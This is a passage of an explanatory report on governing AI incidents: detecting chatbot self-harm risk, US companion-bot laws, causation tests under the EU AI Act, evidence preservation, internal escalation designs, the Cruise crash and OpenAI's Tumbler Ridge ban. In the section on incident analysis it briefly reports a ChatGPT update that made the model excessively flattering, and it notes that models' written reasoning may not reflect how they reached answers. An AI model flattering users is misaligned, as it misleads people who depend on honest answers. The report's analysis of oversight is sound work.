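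If the parents' figures are correct, the rarity of such cases does not explain why nobody stepped in. A classifier that wrongly gives one harmless message in 10,000 a score above 90 per cent would produce about two such scores in 20,000 messages, far fewer than 23. A teenager writing a novel about suicide might also produce 23, since false flags cluster, but a reviewer could probably have recognised fiction quickly. OpenAI's own defence, that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times, also suggests that it recognised signs of danger. The dispute is therefore less about detection than about whether the response was adequate and whether a better one would have saved him. If human review at the time covered only harm to others, as THE Journal's list five months later suggests, even a message with the highest possible self-harm score might not have reached a reviewer.

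### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have begun to require some of this monitoring. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare the laws of twelve states in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year.

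California's law, like the other eleven, requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Providers must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. California is also one of the ten states that give minors extra protection, which generally includes reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and emotional manipulation.

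Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot with a memory and a warm manner may meet that description, but its provider could dispute this. Coverage is harder to dispute in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business uses.

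None of the duties that Tobey and colleagues describe requires a protocol to detect a minimum share of people at risk. A provider whose protocol misses half of them, as in the strict column of the table, might therefore still comply. Hawaii does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which gives its regulators some basis for asking how well a classifier works.

State attorneys general are also using more general laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. These suits give companies a reason to be accurate about how well their monitoring works, but may also discourage them from publishing figures at all.

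The laws of Colorado, Georgia and Oregon come closest to addressing the problem alleged in the Raine case. They require providers to have protocols that include escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, which a provider can hardly do if it scores each message separately. Oregon also requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what more the chatbot should do when a user still talks of suicide after receiving crisis resources, so repeating the same referral a hundred times would probably not be enough.

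## Deciding whether the system caused the harm

OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents both rely on his conversations with ChatGPT, but they disagree about whether the chatbot caused his death. Counting the flagged messages can't resolve that disagreement. Similarly, an alarm about missed sepsis cases or a gap between two groups doesn't show which people would have fared better with a system that worked. After such a signal, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system's error to determine whether the system caused harm.

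### From a signal to a finding

In this invented case, a hospital uses software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. In March, the software returns "no finding" for one patient, and the radiologist accepts this. In November, another doctor diagnoses the patient with advanced lung cancer, sees a small shadow on the March X-ray and reports it to the software's provider.

The investigator first checks whether there was an error. Two radiologists read the March image among fifty others without knowing which patient fell ill, because a tumour is much easier to see for someone who knows where it grew. If neither sees the shadow, the software probably did no worse than an expert would have.

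The investigator then identifies the version that analysed the image and recovers the exact input. If the provider has updated the software twice since March, a test of today's version is weak evidence of what the earlier version did. The image may have changed too, for example if the hospital's archive compressed it afterwards.

A log entry of "no finding" doesn't show what the radiologist saw on her screen. It may have been a green tick, or a score of 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.50. The score would have given her a reason to look again. The investigator needs to know the screen layout in use at the time, how long she spent on the image, and whether she saw the software's result before forming her own view. She can also describe working conditions that no log records, such as a queue of forty unread scans.

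To find out what would have happened without the error, the provider can show the image to other radiologists, again mixed with others. Suppose it tests three groups of twenty:

| What the screen shows | Radiologists who find the shadow |
|---|---|
| The software's wrong "no finding" | 8 of 20 |
| No software output | 14 of 20 |
| The shadow correctly marked | 19 of 20 |

Chance could just about explain the difference between 8 and 14, but is unlikely to explain the difference between 8 and 19. Few providers will recruit sixty radiologists for one case, but even a small blind test is better evidence than asking the original radiologist what she would have done.

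**Severity.** A provider needs a scale that works for rights as well as health. This one is only an illustration:

| Grade | Harm to health | Harm to rights |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death or permanent disability | Months in prison after a false match |
| Serious | A hospital stay | A night in custody, or three months without benefits |
| Moderate | An unnecessary biopsy with full recovery | A wrongful refusal that takes weeks to reverse |
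| Minor | A repeated blood test | A late explanation that changes nothing |

Each case should get one grade for what happened and another for what could easily have happened. EU medical device law already works this way. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), non-binding guidance from a group of Member State representatives, tells manufacturers to consider "less fortunate" circumstances, such as a more vulnerable patient or no one intervening. If they can't rule out that the incident could have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, they must report it as serious. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) notes that the current revision still covers what might have happened without intervention.

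*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting frameworks, one of which also grades harms by how far they can be remedied and how often they occur. The European Commission's draft incident guidance treats the scale of a harm as part of its seriousness. A provider would do better to record the number of people affected separately, so that a grave harm to one person doesn't look moderate.

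The probability that the system contributed to this harm is easy to confuse with the probability that the error will happen again, and both matter. One known case in 40,000 scans is too little data to estimate the second probability well, because the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 7,000 to one in 1.6 million.

A search for similar cases narrows this range, and it works best when it covers the cases that the suspected mechanism would affect. Suppose the software reported "no finding" on 2,400 images from a scanner that the hospital installed in February. Radiologists re-read 400 of them and find six missed shadows, which suggests about 36 in all 2,400, with a plausible range of 13 to 78. The hospital should then re-read the other 2,000, because some of those patients can still get treatment in time.

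### The Commission's test of causation

Under the European Commission's draft, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The draft doesn't require certainty, but it is unclear about how probable the link must be. It refers both to harm that would "reasonably likely" not have occurred and to harm that would more probably not have occurred. A one-in-three chance might meet the looser standard but not the stricter one. The Act requires a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", which supports the looser reading. If somebody has died, a suspected causal link is enough under Article 73(4).

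The result can depend on what the investigator imagines in place of the error. The radiologist in the example missed the shadow, like 12 of the 20 who saw the wrong answer. Assume that anyone who finds the shadow despite a wrong answer would also find it with a correct one or none. Of those 12, 11 would then have found it with a correct mark, but only 6 without any software. If earlier treatment had a 60 per cent chance of preventing the advanced cancer, the probability that the patient would have avoided it is

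with a correct mark: 11/12 × 0.60 = 55 per cent

without any software: 6/12 × 0.60 = 30 per cent

Under the Commission's test, the provider should compare what happened with what would have happened if the software had worked. If it compared its product with no product instead, it would conclude that the product probably didn't cause the harm. The test also refers to the harm "in its concrete form", which could be the more extensive operation that the patient needed because of the eight-month delay. If so, and if prompt treatment would certainly have avoided that operation, the probability that the malfunction caused the harm is 92 per cent.

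An AI system can also cause harm indirectly. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses an image wrongly, which leads a physician to make a harmful decision. In another, software labels a patient low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins also reads the draft guidance as covering harm that occurs only after a clinician's decision.

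The but-for test fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two programs screen job applications independently, and both reject a woman because of her maternity leave. If either had worked properly, the other would still have rejected her, so under the test neither program caused the rejection. Investigators should therefore also ask what would have happened if both had worked properly.

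### A doctor who accepts a wrong reading

The draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. This exclusion doesn't appear in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Providers can't answer for everything that people do with their products, but the exclusion gives them a ready defence whenever a person made the final decision.

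The provider of the X-ray software would point to its instructions, which tell radiologists to examine every image themselves. It would argue that the radiologist failed to do her job and that no one could have expected this. The patient's lawyer would reply that people who work with a usually reliable system come to trust it. The Act treats this as foreseeable, since Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables their overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

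How convincing each side is depends on what the doctor did:

| What happened | The provider's view | The patient's view | Better classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software missed the tumour. She studied the image and agreed. | Her independent judgement caused the harm. | The wrong answer influenced her. | The software contributed. |
| The software missed the tumour. She accepted the answer without opening the image. | She broke the instructions. | Over-reliance under time pressure is foreseeable. | The software contributed, and so did her shortcut. |
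| She used software for adults on a child, despite a clear warning. | This was unexpected use. | The software should have refused the image. | Probably excluded, unless the provider knew that doctors often did this. |
| The software marked the tumour, but she clicked on the wrong patient. | This was an ordinary slip. | The two names looked alike on the screen. | Excluded, unless the design invited the slip. |

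The doctor who never opened the image is the hardest case. She used the system wrongly, but the draft excludes wrong use only if it was also unexpected. If the provider's own logs show that radiologists accept 15 per cent of "no finding" results within five seconds, the provider can hardly call her behaviour unexpected. The test should be what a careful provider would have expected, because a provider shouldn't benefit from failing to check its logs.

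The exclusion should also apply only if the user's error would have caused the harm without the system's error. In the hardest case, the patient would have had a 55 per cent chance of avoiding advanced cancer if the software had marked the shadow, assuming the doctor would have looked at a marked image. The software's failure to mark it therefore still counts as a contribution to the harm, even though the doctor was careless.

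Most software that reads scans is a medical device, so the provider would normally report this case under device law, which favours the patient more. Manufacturers must report an incident if the device "cannot reasonably be excluded as a contributory cause", or if they are in doubt. In deciding, they should consider medical plausibility, clinicians' opinions and earlier similar incidents. A delayed diagnosis counts as indirect harm, and an error caused by the screen's design counts as an incident.

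MDCG also treats training and sales material as part of the device. A manufacturer may blame the harm on a doctor who relied too heavily on the system. If its brochure promised that radiologists could "clear normal scans in seconds", the brochure is evidence that the manufacturer encouraged that over-reliance.

The reporting form can also influence the classification. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* separates direct causes from contributing factors and lists overreliance separately from human error. With those categories, a provider can record the doctor's part without having to name either her or the software as the only cause.

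### Harm that no single case can prove

Suppose biased recruitment software rejects 30 of 100 applicants, and a fair system would have rejected 20 of those 30. The bias kept the other ten off the shortlist. If nobody can tell which ten, each of the 30 has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so no applicant can show that the bias probably made the difference. Investigators who take the cases one by one will therefore find causation unproven in all 30, even though the bias caused ten of the rejections.

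In practice, an investigator often knows only the two rejection rates. If the software rejects a share *p* of applicants and a fair system would reject a share *q*, the probability that a rejected person lost out because of the bias is at least

1 − *q*/*p*

Suppose a biased system rejects 30 of every 100 people and a fair one would reject 20. The probability that the fair system would have accepted a person the biased one rejected is at least 1 − 0.20/0.30, or one third. It could be higher, because the fair system might have rejected some people the biased one accepted. If only 12 of the fair system's 20 rejections were among the 30, it would have accepted the other 18, and the probability is 60 per cent. The rates alone guarantee a probability above one half only if the biased system rejects more than twice as many people as the fair one.

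For reporting, the provider should treat the 30 rejections as one event. It then knows that the software caused harm, even if it can't name the victims. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread across many people as one of the field's open problems, and the Commission's draft doesn't solve it. Device law partly solves it by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain lesser incidents, without proving the cause of each one. A similar duty in the AI Act would alert authorities to such patterns without a dispute over every applicant.

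Compensation is harder. If each lost place is worth €3,000, a court that requires a probability above 50 per cent awards nothing, although the total loss is €30,000. If the software rejected 45 people instead, including the same 20, the probability would be 56 per cent. All 45 could then win, and the employer would pay €135,000 for losses of €75,000. Paying each person in proportion to the probability gives the right total in both cases, but it underpays those who lost out and pays others who lost nothing.

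A new decision is often a better remedy than money. A welfare office can reassess all 30 applications with a corrected system or by hand, and pay what it owes. An employer that has already filled the job can't do this. But if the software deducted points from every woman because of her sex, each woman can complain about that treatment without having to prove that she would otherwise have made the shortlist.

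### Methods from medicine and accident investigation

Drug-safety specialists have long had to decide whether a medicine caused a patient's illness. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* describes two levels of this work. For individual patients, assessors use clinical judgement, often with a standard scale. For whole populations, they use statistics to check, for example, whether reports of liver damage are unusually common for one drug. A provider deciding whether its AI system harmed rejected applicants also needs to look at both individual cases and overall patterns.

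The Naranjo scale uses ten questions to judge whether a drug caused a patient's illness, including whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, improved when the patient stopped, and returned when the patient took it again, and whether something else could explain it. The total score rates the drug as a definite, probable, possible or doubtful cause. The WHO-UMC scale has similar grades and also lets assessors record that they lack the information to judge. That option would suit many reports on AI systems, which often leave out basic facts.

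*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* warns that such methods are slow and that their results vary between assessors. Some of the questions also fit software badly. Asking whether the harm eased after use stopped may help link a rash to a drug, but it can't help link a missed tumour to X-ray software, because the tumour will remain after the software is switched off.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that nobody fully understands how some widely prescribed drugs work. Specialists can still find out that such a drug causes harm. Similarly, a provider doesn't have to explain every calculation inside its model before accepting that the model contributed to an injury.

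Root-cause analysis is a method from accident investigation for tracing a chain of causes. HFACS, a scheme from aviation, sorts these causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, supervision, and the organisation. At the hospital, the unsafe act was the radiologist's acceptance of a wrong answer. The forty scans she had waiting made this more likely, no one checked how quickly staff accepted results, and managers had bought the software to save time.

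In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this approach to AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. They divide causes into faults in how developers built the system, conditions of the particular task, and errors in how the system handled information or acted on it. Causes can also combine. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

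The method's weakness is that analysts choose where to stop. A provider may stop when it finds a careless doctor, and a hospital when it finds a faulty model. A fault tree makes it harder to stop early because it shows which failures have to occur together. If the software misses 5 per cent of tumours, and doctors who see a wrong "no finding" miss 60 per cent of those, as they did in the blind test, then software and doctor both miss 3 per cent of tumours. If the doctors missed only 30 per cent, as they do when working alone, the figure would be 1.5 per cent. The software's influence on the doctor therefore accounts for half of the tumours that both miss, and an analyst who examined the software and the doctor separately would overlook it.

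### Replaying the logged inputs

An investigator can safely repeat an exposure to software by running the stored input again on a separate computer, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again to see whether she falls ill would be dangerous.

Running the version from March should reproduce the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is incomplete. If an earlier version marks the shadow, an update probably introduced the fault. Running all 100 job applications through a corrected version can also identify the ten people who could not be identified from the statistics, provided everyone accepts that version as fair.

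To let investigators replay an incident, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the system's exact version and runtime settings as well as the input. The settings include the random seed, a number that fixes the system's random choices. If the system uses tools, investigators also need the state of those tools, because a web search may return different pages a month later. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange for no storage at all. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model therefore needs to keep its own records.

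If the system's outputs vary between runs, a single replay proves little. An investigator can run the same input 200 times through both the faulty version and the corrected one. Suppose the faulty version gives the harmful answer in 30 per cent of runs and the corrected version in 10 per cent. By the same formula as for the applicants, the probability that the corrected version would have avoided the harmful answer is at least 1 − 0.10/0.30, or two thirds.

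Conversations are harder to replay, because each message from the user responds to the chatbot's last reply. Once a corrected version gives a different reply, the user's later messages in the log no longer fit, and nobody knows what the user would have written. Replay can show that a safer reply was possible at a given point in the conversation, but not that it would have changed what the user did. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer can suggest where an error began, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

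### Preserving the evidence

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it without delay. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article does not require their permission.

The European Commission's draft interprets "altering" broadly, to include changes to logs and monitoring tools, software updates, hardware replacements, configuration changes and overwriting training data. An urgent fix is usually a software update, so the provider should give notice before installing it, even though a fix isn't strictly an investigation.

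For the X-ray software, the provider and the hospital should freeze:

- the model that read the image, with the versions before and after it and the record of changes
- the thresholds, settings and code that prepare the image and display the result
- the image as the software received it, and the screen as the radiologist saw it
- the logs and monitoring alerts, with automatic deletion switched off
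- the training data, or at least a fixed copy of the version that the provider used
- the instructions, training material and sales material in use at the time
- the hospital's records of who worked that day, how many scans they had and how long they spent on each

The hospital holds some of this evidence, but Article 73(6) binds only the provider. The provider should therefore specify in the contract who preserves which evidence and how quickly. Both should store the preserved data separately and limit access to them, because they contain patients' records. Preserving evidence doesn't justify keeping all data on every patient.

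Preserving evidence can conflict with protecting patients when the faulty system is still in use. Every day without a fix may mean more missed tumours, but installing the fix could destroy the only copy of the version that missed them. The provider can usually avoid this choice. The hospital stops using the software or has a second radiologist read every image, which protects patients while the provider copies the system and notifies the authority. The provider then installs the fix.

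Preserving the evidence is harder when a system retrains itself every night, like the triage software in Ferrario's hospital, because the evidence changes even if nobody touches it. The provider has to stop the retraining first, and it will have past versions only if it stored them before anyone reported harm. Some systems, such as one that controls a power grid, can't simply be switched off. If lives are at risk and there is no time to make a full copy, the provider should send the authority a short notice, save the settings and recent logs, and install the fix.

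## How a safety finding moves up inside the provider

An investigator who finds out why software missed a tumour rarely has the authority to switch it off. She may be an engineer or a clinician several levels below the people who deal with customers and shareholders. Her finding protects patients only once it reaches someone with that authority.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. It must include procedures for post-market monitoring and for reporting serious incidents, as well as an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

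The article contains almost nothing about who may stop a system. Article 20 requires "the provider" to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, but a provider is usually a company, so someone in it needs the authority to act. The Act is more specific about the people who use the software. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. A nurse can therefore stop triage software in her own department, but the Act does not specify who at the provider can stop it in all twelve hospitals. A provider could probably comply with a framework that lets only the chief executive suspend a product and requires them to consult the head of sales first.

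The 2026 Omnibus reworded the paragraph on proportionality. The text published by the Future of Life Institute requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and specifically mentions small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and "small mid-cap" companies. They must still work with the rigour needed to make their systems comply. In a company of twelve people, one employee can reasonably both receive and assess reports. But making the founder who negotiates the contracts the only person who can suspend the product is a poor way to save effort.

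### What the European standard adds

A provider that wants more detail can consult EN 18286, a new European standard on quality management for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a decision by the European Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act and a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17. Providers can also comply in other ways.

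The draft from the year before, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows what the standards bodies had in mind, though they put it out for comment and may have changed the wording since. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility, and the choice of verb matters a good deal here:

| What the draft covers | Force |
|---|---|
| The provider defines responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system | Required |
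| A specific role is accountable for approving the measures that control risks | Required |
| Procedures define what counts as a breach of quality objectives, which can be a single event or several over a set period | Required, as applicable |
| Procedures let deployers report serious incidents and suspend use | Required |
| The provider names internal contacts and sets up an escalation process for serious incidents | Recommended |
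| Staff have a channel for raising concerns, with anonymity and protection from reprisals | Optional |

The first row is the most useful because an auditor can ask who has the authority to suspend a given system, and a provider with no answer has failed a requirement. But the clauses on roles and incidents do not specify who that person should be or how independent of sales they should be. Counting several events together also helps in the case of the two hundred rejected applicants, whose files the provider closes one by one.

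The weak verbs in the last two rows are harder to defend. An escalation process is how bad news reaches senior staff, and a small provider short of time will naturally do what is required first. If the final text keeps these verbs, a company could conform to the standard without giving its engineers a safe way to complain about their own manager.

### Five levels and their powers

The design below is for the fictional company that supplies triage software to twelve hospitals. Neither the Act nor the standard prescribes it. Each level's time limit starts when that level receives the case and runs day and night.

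| Level | What arrives | Time limit | What it may decide | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: the support desk | Tickets, complaints, hospitals' reports, monitoring alarms | 4 hours | Pass a report on, or handle it as a technical fault if nobody could have been harmed | The reporter's own words, the time, the site and the software version |
| First assessment: a clinician and an engineer on duty | Alarms and every report of possible harm | 12 hours | Pause the software at one hospital, escalate the case, or close it | The logs, a provisional grade of severity, and the reason for closing |
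| Safety review group: clinicians, engineers, a lawyer and a specialist in fundamental rights | Cases the assessors confirm or cannot explain, and those that a trigger sends | 24 hours | Suspend the software at several hospitals, or recommend suspending it everywhere | The evidence and each member's opinion, including dissent |
| Named executive, who does not run sales or product development | The group's recommendation and any dissent | 4 hours | Suspend the software everywhere without asking anyone | A signed decision with reasons |
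| Board | Every suspension, and every refusal to follow a recommendation to suspend | Told within 24 hours | Overrule the executive by a recorded vote, and provide money and staff | The minutes |

If a case uses up every time limit, the executive decides on it after 44 hours, just within the shortest legal deadline for reporting a serious incident.

One person can pause the software, but restarting it takes both the executive and the review group, because a patient harmed by a premature restart may never recover, while an unnecessary pause costs money and causes some inconvenience until someone reverses it. A pause can also harm people if the software normally catches illnesses that nurses miss, so the executive has to compare the software with whatever the hospital would use instead.

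Even conscientious people lose cases when there are several levels. If each of the first three passes on 80 per cent of the real dangers it receives, only about half of them reach the executive (0.8³ = 0.51). Triggers reduce the loss by moving certain cases up regardless of anyone's opinion:

- If a patient dies or goes into intensive care after a reported error, the case goes to the review group, whatever the first assessor concludes.
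- If the same fault appears at a second hospital, the review group gets the case that day.
- If a level misses its time limit, the case moves to the next one automatically.
- If anyone who worked on a case objects in writing to closing it, the next level decides.
- If someone proposes to loosen a safety threshold, the executive decides, with figures on who is likely to be harmed. British police chiefs had no such rule when they reversed their stricter facial-recognition threshold after a month.

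### One report, from a nurse to the board

At 08:10 on a Tuesday, a nurse writes to the support desk: "Man, 71, marked low priority last night. Septic shock this morning, now in intensive care." The words "intensive care" are a trigger, so the desk passes the ticket to the assessors at 08:40 and the review group gets a notice that a case is coming. Without this trigger, the desk might have filed the ticket under training, since the software is running and nobody has reported an outage.

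The clinician on duty finds in the log that the man's blood lactate, which often rises in severe sepsis, was 4.1. The software reads lactate values as milligrams per decilitre, and 4.1 would be harmless in that unit. However, the hospital's laboratory had switched nine days earlier to millimoles per litre, a unit about nine times larger, so the true value was about 37 milligrams per decilitre, which is dangerously high. She pauses the software at that hospital at 12:30. The engineer then searches the other hospitals' logs for a sudden ninefold drop in lactate and finds it at two more, both of which use the same laboratory company.

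The review group meets at 16:00. If each hospital sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, the three have treated about 3,700 since the change. Only some of them had a lactate test, and the logs show 31 patients whose true lactate value was high but who were labelled low priority. The group asks the hospitals to check on all 31 immediately, because some may be at home getting worse.

Its members disagree about the other nine hospitals. An engineer wants to suspend the software everywhere, since nobody yet knows whether other measurements have changed units too. A clinician replies that at each hospital the software normally identifies about three very sick patients a month whom nurses would have missed. Suspending it at nine hospitals for a week, the clinician says, would put about six patients at risk. They recommend suspending it at the three affected hospitals and checking the units of every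 measurement at the others before midnight, and they record the engineer's dissent.

The head of sales asks the executive to wait until Friday, when one of the three hospitals is due to renew its contract. He has no vote, but the executive records his request. At 19:30, 11 hours and 20 minutes after the nurse's message, the executive suspends the software at all three hospitals and orders the checks at the other nine, with an automatic pause for any hospital that fails. The board learns of the decision the next morning, and a director asks why the software accepted a ninefold fall in a vital measurement without an alarm.

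Most of the work in this case was routine. The triggers mattered because they kept the support desk from closing the ticket as a training problem, and because the discovery of the second hospital did not have to wait for someone to decide it was important.

### Comparable roles in medicine and general-purpose AI

Since 2021, medical-device makers in the EU have had to appoint a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs suitable qualifications or experience and must make sure the company checks its devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors products on the market and reports incidents. The company may not put this person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. Very small firms can use an outsider who is permanently available to them.

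Pharmaceutical companies must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. This person must live and work in the EU, and sets up and maintains the company's safety monitoring. The company must give this person enough authority to influence how well the monitoring works. Regulators can also contact this person with concerns about a drug.

Neither law expressly gives these people the power to take a product off the market. If managers ignore a compliance officer's advice, she may get the blame for a decision she opposed. That is why the triage company's executive has an explicit power to suspend. Still, creating a post for a protected and qualified person whom the regulator can reach would be a clear improvement on Article 17, which requires companies to allocate responsibilities but doesn't create one.

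The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a different class of provider. Its safety chapter is for companies whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and they sign it voluntarily. A maker of triage software would not normally be one of them. The code is useful for comparison because it separates four responsibilities that companies often mix up:

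| Responsibility in the code | What it involves | Typical holder | Nearest equivalent at the triage company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board | The board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives and the heads of research or product | The head of product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product development | The named executive and the review group |
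| Assurance | Giving the board an independent opinion on whether the process works | Internal or external auditors | None yet |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses how to interpret this part of the code. It concentrates on the division of the four responsibilities, because that part most needs clarification, and offers companies a detailed checklist. It also covers the resources that the code requires for these people, including staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access to information is easy to neglect, but a safety executive who has to ask the product team for every log will see only what that team finds time to send.

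The code gives ownership of the risk to managers who also build and sell the product. This is reasonable because they understand the product best and can change it fastest, but their bonuses and reputations may depend on keeping it running. A provider can act quickly and still guard against this conflict of interest by letting the product manager and the safety executive each suspend a system alone, while requiring the safety executive's consent to restart it.

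The triage company should also fill the gap in the last row by having someone outside the chain check how the chain handles cases and report to the board instead of the executive.

### Cruise: more than a hundred people knew

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her. Cruise said in a statement that the car wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and pulled forward about 20 feet (six metres), dragging her.

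Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, shows that word of the crash spread quickly inside the company. Staff opened a virtual "war room" that evening and held a meeting at 12:15 a.m. An engineer sent a message about the crash at 3:45, the crisis management team met at 6:00 and senior leaders met at 6:45. By that morning, the leadership had discussed the dragging. More than 100 employees, including some of those who briefed officials that day, knew about it before the meetings with officials.

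What outsiders learned varied a great deal:

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Federal road safety agency | Staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video, and sent a copy within hours | Nothing in the first meeting |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The full video, according to staff, though a forensic review could not establish which version | Nothing in the first meeting |
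| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without connection problems | A full discussion, according to staff |
| State utilities commission | Nothing that day; staff say it declined an offer to see the video | Not the full details, according to the commission |
| Journalists | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit her | Nothing |

Cruise's staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself". They assumed that officials would watch it, see the dragging and ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept people from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not describe what it showed.

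The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early reports that the company's car had caused the crash. Staff therefore described the other driver's role but left out that the Cruise car had dragged the victim. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* adds that the company did not update its press statement after learning of the dragging. According to SFist's *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa in Form of Third Party Report* (2024), the firm also blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's conclusion that Cruise showed "a basic misunderstanding of what regulatory authorities need to know".

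The law firm found no evidence that Cruise's leaders deliberately tried to mislead regulators. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed none of the officials who said Cruise had kept facts from them. In 2024, Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the federal safety agency, which makes the firm's account harder to accept in full.

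Cruise would have scored well if its escalation process had been judged only on how fast news reached the top. The information arrived overnight, but nobody was responsible for making sure that every authority heard it. Telling them that the car had dragged the woman about six metres would have taken a few seconds, but when a hundred people know something, each can easily assume that a colleague will mention it. The triage company could prevent this by having its executive sign a short factual account of what happened to the injured person, which everyone who briefs outsiders must read aloud.

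The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The law firm's mandate did not cover the safety of the vehicles, including whether Cruise should have stopped its cars sooner.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), systems that scan for misuse had detected the account. According to the AI Incident Database, software flagged her chats about scenarios involving gun violence, and staff then reviewed them.

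The account therefore passed through several of the stages a good process should have. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents families suing OpenAI, so its version is partisan, but OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the decision not to go to the police.

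OpenAI told the Canadian radio station 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral but found that the activity did not meet its threshold (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). Edelson quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An officer confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

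The company had a serious reason for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose a chatbot company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners later attack someone (these figures are invented). If the company reported every ban, the police would receive 2,000 reports for each attacker. They would question thousands of people who had written violent fiction or vented their anger, and some of those visits could end badly.

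But there were options between reporting everyone and reporting almost nobody. If reviewers disagreed about 200 of the 10,000 accounts, and these included two of the five attackers, reporting only the disputed accounts would produce 100 reports for each attacker among them. That may still be too many for the police, but it is few enough for a specialist in violence prevention to read first. Disagreement among trained reviewers is valuable information, and leaders make little use of it if they simply settle the dispute. Under the triage company's rules, a written objection would have sent the case upwards with the reasons attached, and a refusal to act on a recommendation would have gone to the board.

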